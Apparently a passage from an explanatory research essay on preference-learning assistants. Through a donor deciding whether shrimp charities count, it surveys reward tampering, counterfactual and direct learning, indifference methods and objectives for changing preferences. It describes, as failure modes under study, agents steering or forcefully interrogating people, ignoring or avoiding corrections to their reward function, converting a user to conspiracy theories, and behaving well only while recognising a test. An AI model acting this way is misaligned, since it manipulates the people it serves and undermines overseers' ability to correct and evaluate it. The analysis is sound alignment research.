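The assistant might also act on an answer that nobody gave, since it needn't ask if it can predict the reply to the default question. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that such an agent may even ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy. Suppose the donor visits a shrimp farm at the assistant's suggestion and then says that shrimp don't count. If the donor would have said yes without the visit, the assistant will keep funding shrimp.

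The formula has an odder consequence if the donor's reply to the default question would be a matter of chance. If, in the assistant's model of the world, either reply is equally likely and nothing has yet fixed which one it will be, each reward function keeps a probability of one half whatever the donor says. The assistant then averages the two and funds shrimp without asking. To make the real reply count, its designers have to model the donor as someone whose reply is already fixed but unknown. That is reasonable if the donor has a view, but if the donor hasn't formed one, it ignores the possibility that the reply is still a matter of chance.

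### Treating answers as evidence

In direct learning, the agent's goal is a reward function that the person already has in their head, and the person's answers are only evidence about it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a babysitting robot that its makers programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot to stop. A robot that learned its goal from her behavior could infer that she doesn't want the children to go.

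Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when such an agent would have a reason to tamper with the answers. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. With direct learning, the path through the donor's answer is:

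$$\text{question} \to \text{answer} \to \text{funding decision} \to \text{result} \to \text{reward}$$

The answer affects the reward only by informing the agent's own later decision. So the agent's only reason to influence the answer is to make it more informative about the reward function. This guarantee depends on three assumptions, each of which could fail for the donor:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
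|---|---|
| The answer affects the world only through what the agent does next | The donor posts the answer online, and other people start giving to shrimp charities |
| What the person wants doesn't affect how the world changes | Donors who care about shrimp also make larger gifts later |
| The reward doesn't depend on the answer itself | The donor's answer settles what the instruction means |

If the donor already meant one sense and the assumptions hold, direct learning does better than just removing the reason to steer, because it gives the assistant an incentive to get a clear and honest answer. That incentive may be too strong, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to learn more about their preferences.

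The designers also have to tell the agent how likely each answer is, given what the person wants and how the agent asked. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never sees the true reward function. One option is the noisy-choice model from robotics, but it doesn't cover answers the agent has distorted. An agent that took every answer at face value wouldn't slant a question on purpose, since it would believe slanting made no difference, but it could slant one by accident and then trust the answer. Counterfactual learning avoids this difficulty if the agent can learn from experience how people respond to questions.

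If the donor's answer creates the value, the third assumption fails. The answer then directly affects the reward, so the assistant may have a reason to influence it. Designers could still build a direct learner that assumes the donor had a hidden view all along. It would have no reason to steer the answer, but if the donor said yes this year and no next year, it would treat one of the answers as a mistake when the donor had made a new decision.

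### The same score for either answer

Designers could let the reward depend on the answer but make the agent indifferent to which answer it gets. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses methods whose aims include making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate the event's probability.

Designers could give the donor's assistant an extra 90 points whenever the donor says "narrow". After the 1-point penalty for asking, it would score 99 with either answer, so it would gain nothing by steering. This works even if the donor has no prior view, because it doesn't require a correct answer. But it takes away the assistant's reason to ask well. If the donor meant "broad" and a confusing question led them to say "narrow", the assistant would still score 99.

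The size of the adjustment also determines whether the assistant asks. Designers could also make the answers worth the same by taking 90 points away from "broad". Asking would then be worth 9 points, and the assistant would score higher by funding shrimp immediately, which averages 50.

Everitt and colleagues describe a related design in which the agent evaluates its plans by its current reward function and plans as if that function will never change. In their small gridworld example, the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favors rocks, which visiting the user corrects. An agent that plans to keep its reward function avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent with the related design ignores future changes, so it has no reason to avoid the user, gets the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to seek the user out, so a donor with such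 an assistant would need a separate rule that made it ask.

### Separate questioners and fixed questions

One system could ask the question while another acts on the answer. The questioner would get the same score whatever the donor said, so it would have no incentive to favor either reply. Researchers have built separate questioners, including CLARITI and the model that Deng, Li and colleagues trained for customer-service agents. But the goal was to get more tasks done, and nobody seems to have tested whether a separate questioner steers people less.

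Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a similar division within one system. They separate the AI's actions from what they call the interaction structure, which covers how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input. The AI learns its own actions, while designers and institutions control the interaction structure. They haven't tried this proposal with users.

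A questioner separate from the agent could be rewarded for accuracy, as CIGAsk is in training, if the donor already has a view. Otherwise there is no accuracy to measure, but the separation still removes one incentive to steer the answer. A separate questioner isn't necessarily neutral, though. The three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment shifted people's stated values in much the same direction, even though they had no obvious incentive to.

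A fixed question would stop the assistant from choosing words that suit it. If shrimp projects are cheap this month, the donor still gets the same question as last month. But someone has to write that question, and the order of the questions alone can have a large effect. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* gives an example from American surveys in 1950:

| Should these journalists be able to report freely? | Communist journalists first | American journalists first |
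|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists in the United States | 36% | 73% |
| American journalists in the Soviet Union | 66% | 90% |

A balanced format would put each question first for half the people, and about 55% would then support the communist journalists. This is a fair way to run a survey, but the 55% is an average of the results from the two orders, not a true level of support that they had distorted. Some people surely had firm views about press freedom, but many others seem to have had no answer independent of the order. Balancing also does little for a single donor, who has to hear one of the questions first.

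Even if the question's wording is fixed, the assistant still chooses when to ask it, and could do so just after a long conversation about shrimp. A fixed question also can't be adapted to what someone doesn't know, and in the sweater study many people wanted examples or explanations before they answered. A standard page of facts about both projects might help, though its author would have to decide what to include.

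### No fact for the answer to track

According to *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, the result of an uninfluenceable process can depend only on an outside fact that the agent cannot control. If it is indeterminate whether shrimp count, no such fact exists until the donor answers, and by then the assistant has had its chance to influence the answer.

Armstrong, who helped develop counterfactual learning, has also written about this difficulty. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares the question of whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which the referee allowed a goal Diego Maradona had scored with his hand. Nobody has searched for the teapot, but it is either there or it isn't. We already know all the relevant facts about the match, but whether Argentina really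 won depends on whether winning means getting the official result or beating the other team within the rules.

Armstrong thinks that researchers often claim people have a true reward function and offer a procedure for finding it, when the procedure actually defines one. If the procedure gives strange results, someone who believes in a true reward function will try to make the procedure more accurate, and may not ask whether it is a good definition of what people value.

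According to the post on underdefined values, if chance facts about people's lives determine their values, a powerful enough agent can manipulate the values by manipulating those facts. If no such facts determine them, the values remain unsettled, and an agent trying to satisfy them won't know what to do. A counterfactual default supplies the missing fact by stipulation, but somebody has to choose the stipulation. Armstrong asks whether the way we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and answers, "do you want it to?" If people's drunk and sober values differ, somebody has to decide whether to include the drunk ones, and that person will probably be sober when deciding.

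One objection is that the fact was already in the donor's head. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one reader argues that people's values are implicit in the algorithm their brain runs, and so exist before they do or say anything. Another replies that preferences about the distant future form only through reflection. The donor's brain may well determine how they would reply to each version of the question. But if those replies conflict, somebody still has to choose which version counts.

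Armstrong's contribution to that discussion suggests a practical test. Some values come out the same in many counterfactual situations, while others depend heavily on the details, so a developer could run counterfactual learning with several defaults. If the donor would say yes under all of them, it hardly matters who chose the default. If the answers differ, whoever chooses the default is also choosing the value, and the assistant's designers shouldn't do that without anyone noticing.

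Fixing the process in advance has another drawback. If the donor can still change their mind, the process is almost certainly riggable, because the assistant can try to change the donor's mind. Locking in the first answer would prevent this, but then nothing the donor learned later would count. The designers would also have to define exactly what counts as asking and what counts as the donor. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify, though they don't provide one.

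### Eight ways to count changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a better objective could solve the problem. In its model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. For example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially doesn't want to see. The first one scores −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. If the AI maximizes the total of Bob's moment-to-moment satisfaction over three or more steps, it will convert him.

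Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Gives the AI even more freedom to influence people |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock them in |
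| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can't use improvements that the AI makes possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present step, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
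| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Each objective either led to undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that the AI could do little. Current methods have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on people's ratings resembles the final reward objective, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

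The natural-shifts objective has an AI serve the preferences a person would have had without it, which is close to counterfactual learning with inaction as the default. The AI no longer benefits from changing the standard it is judged by, but it can still change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but wouldn't pursue this without encouragement, and he would hate it if he became one. An AI with this objective will push him into poetry and keep him there, because without the AI he would still have longed to be a poet.

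Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD is the most cautious approach. The AI may follow a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the AI must choose one that can't be improved under one reward function without making it worse under another.

If doing nothing is worth zero on both of the donor's precisifications, this rule excludes the assistant's costly steering, which was worth 55 on the broad one and −45 on the narrow one. It permits funding either project immediately, so it doesn't settle which to choose. It also excludes asking a neutral question when the donor is equally likely to give either answer, because asking is worth 4 on the narrow precisification and 54 on the broad one, and flipping a coin without asking is worth 1 point more on each. Under this rule, the donor's reply can't count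 as changing what the assistant ought to do.

Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI knew every possible reward function and how its actions would affect them. This strengthens their negative result, since the problem arises even with perfect knowledge. Their very simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to choose between extreme caution and difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable.

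Kanwal and Tran also think that ParetoUD is too conservative, and that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences. Their system would try to improve people's well-being within limits on how it changes them. One limit is on conflict between someone's short-term wants and their deeper values. Another is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when they look back at the end. But Bob would be delighted if he had been thoroughly converted, so reflective endorsement wouldn't rule out converting him. Kanwal and Tran want other limits to prevent this, including limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Somebody would still have to decide how much of each to allow.

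### Helping and steering

A donor who has never thought about shrimp may need help to form a view, and any help will influence that view. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that most people accept a pleasant ten-minute conversation but object to brainwashing, and asks what happens when a conversation is both. No human can overwhelm most other people in ten minutes, but a sufficiently persuasive AI might. Rules against lies and threats are still worthwhile, but they wouldn't prevent this kind of persuasion.

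Comparing the donor's view with the one they ought to have reached doesn't work either, because nothing settles what that view is. The mathematics also can't separate desirable influence from undesirable influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence on Bob can seem desirable if his story is told differently, even though none of the numbers change. For example, many people would be glad that the AI persisted if it were introducing him to exercise.

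A more defensible line between helping and steering depends on why the assistant chose its words. An assistant that is helping would ask the same question whichever answer benefited it. Developers could test this with simulated donors by swapping the scores for hens and shrimp and changing nothing else. If the assistant emphasizes shrimp nerves when shrimp score highly and the number of hens when hens do, it is steering. Developers don't need to know the correct answer about shrimp to run this test, because it measures only how the assistant's behavior changes with the scores. The test would miss an assistant that always favors shrimp out of habit, and a capable assistant might recognize the test and behave well only while it lasted.

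A second check is whether the assistant withholds information from the donor. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering if it leaves the person's observations less informative about the state of the world than another available action would. An assistant that hides the hen project's results would fail this check. The check detects only some steering, because an assistant could show the donor everything but in an order that favors one side.

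Neither check identifies the answer the donor would have given without any influence, because there may be no such answer. But the donor can choose how they want the assistant to influence them. For example, they could ask for a page from each charity and a week to think before any unusual request, and say that they may change their mind afterwards. The assistant could try to steer that choice too, but this would be harder if the donor chose before either of them knew which projects would come up, because the assistant couldn't yet tell which procedure would favor it.
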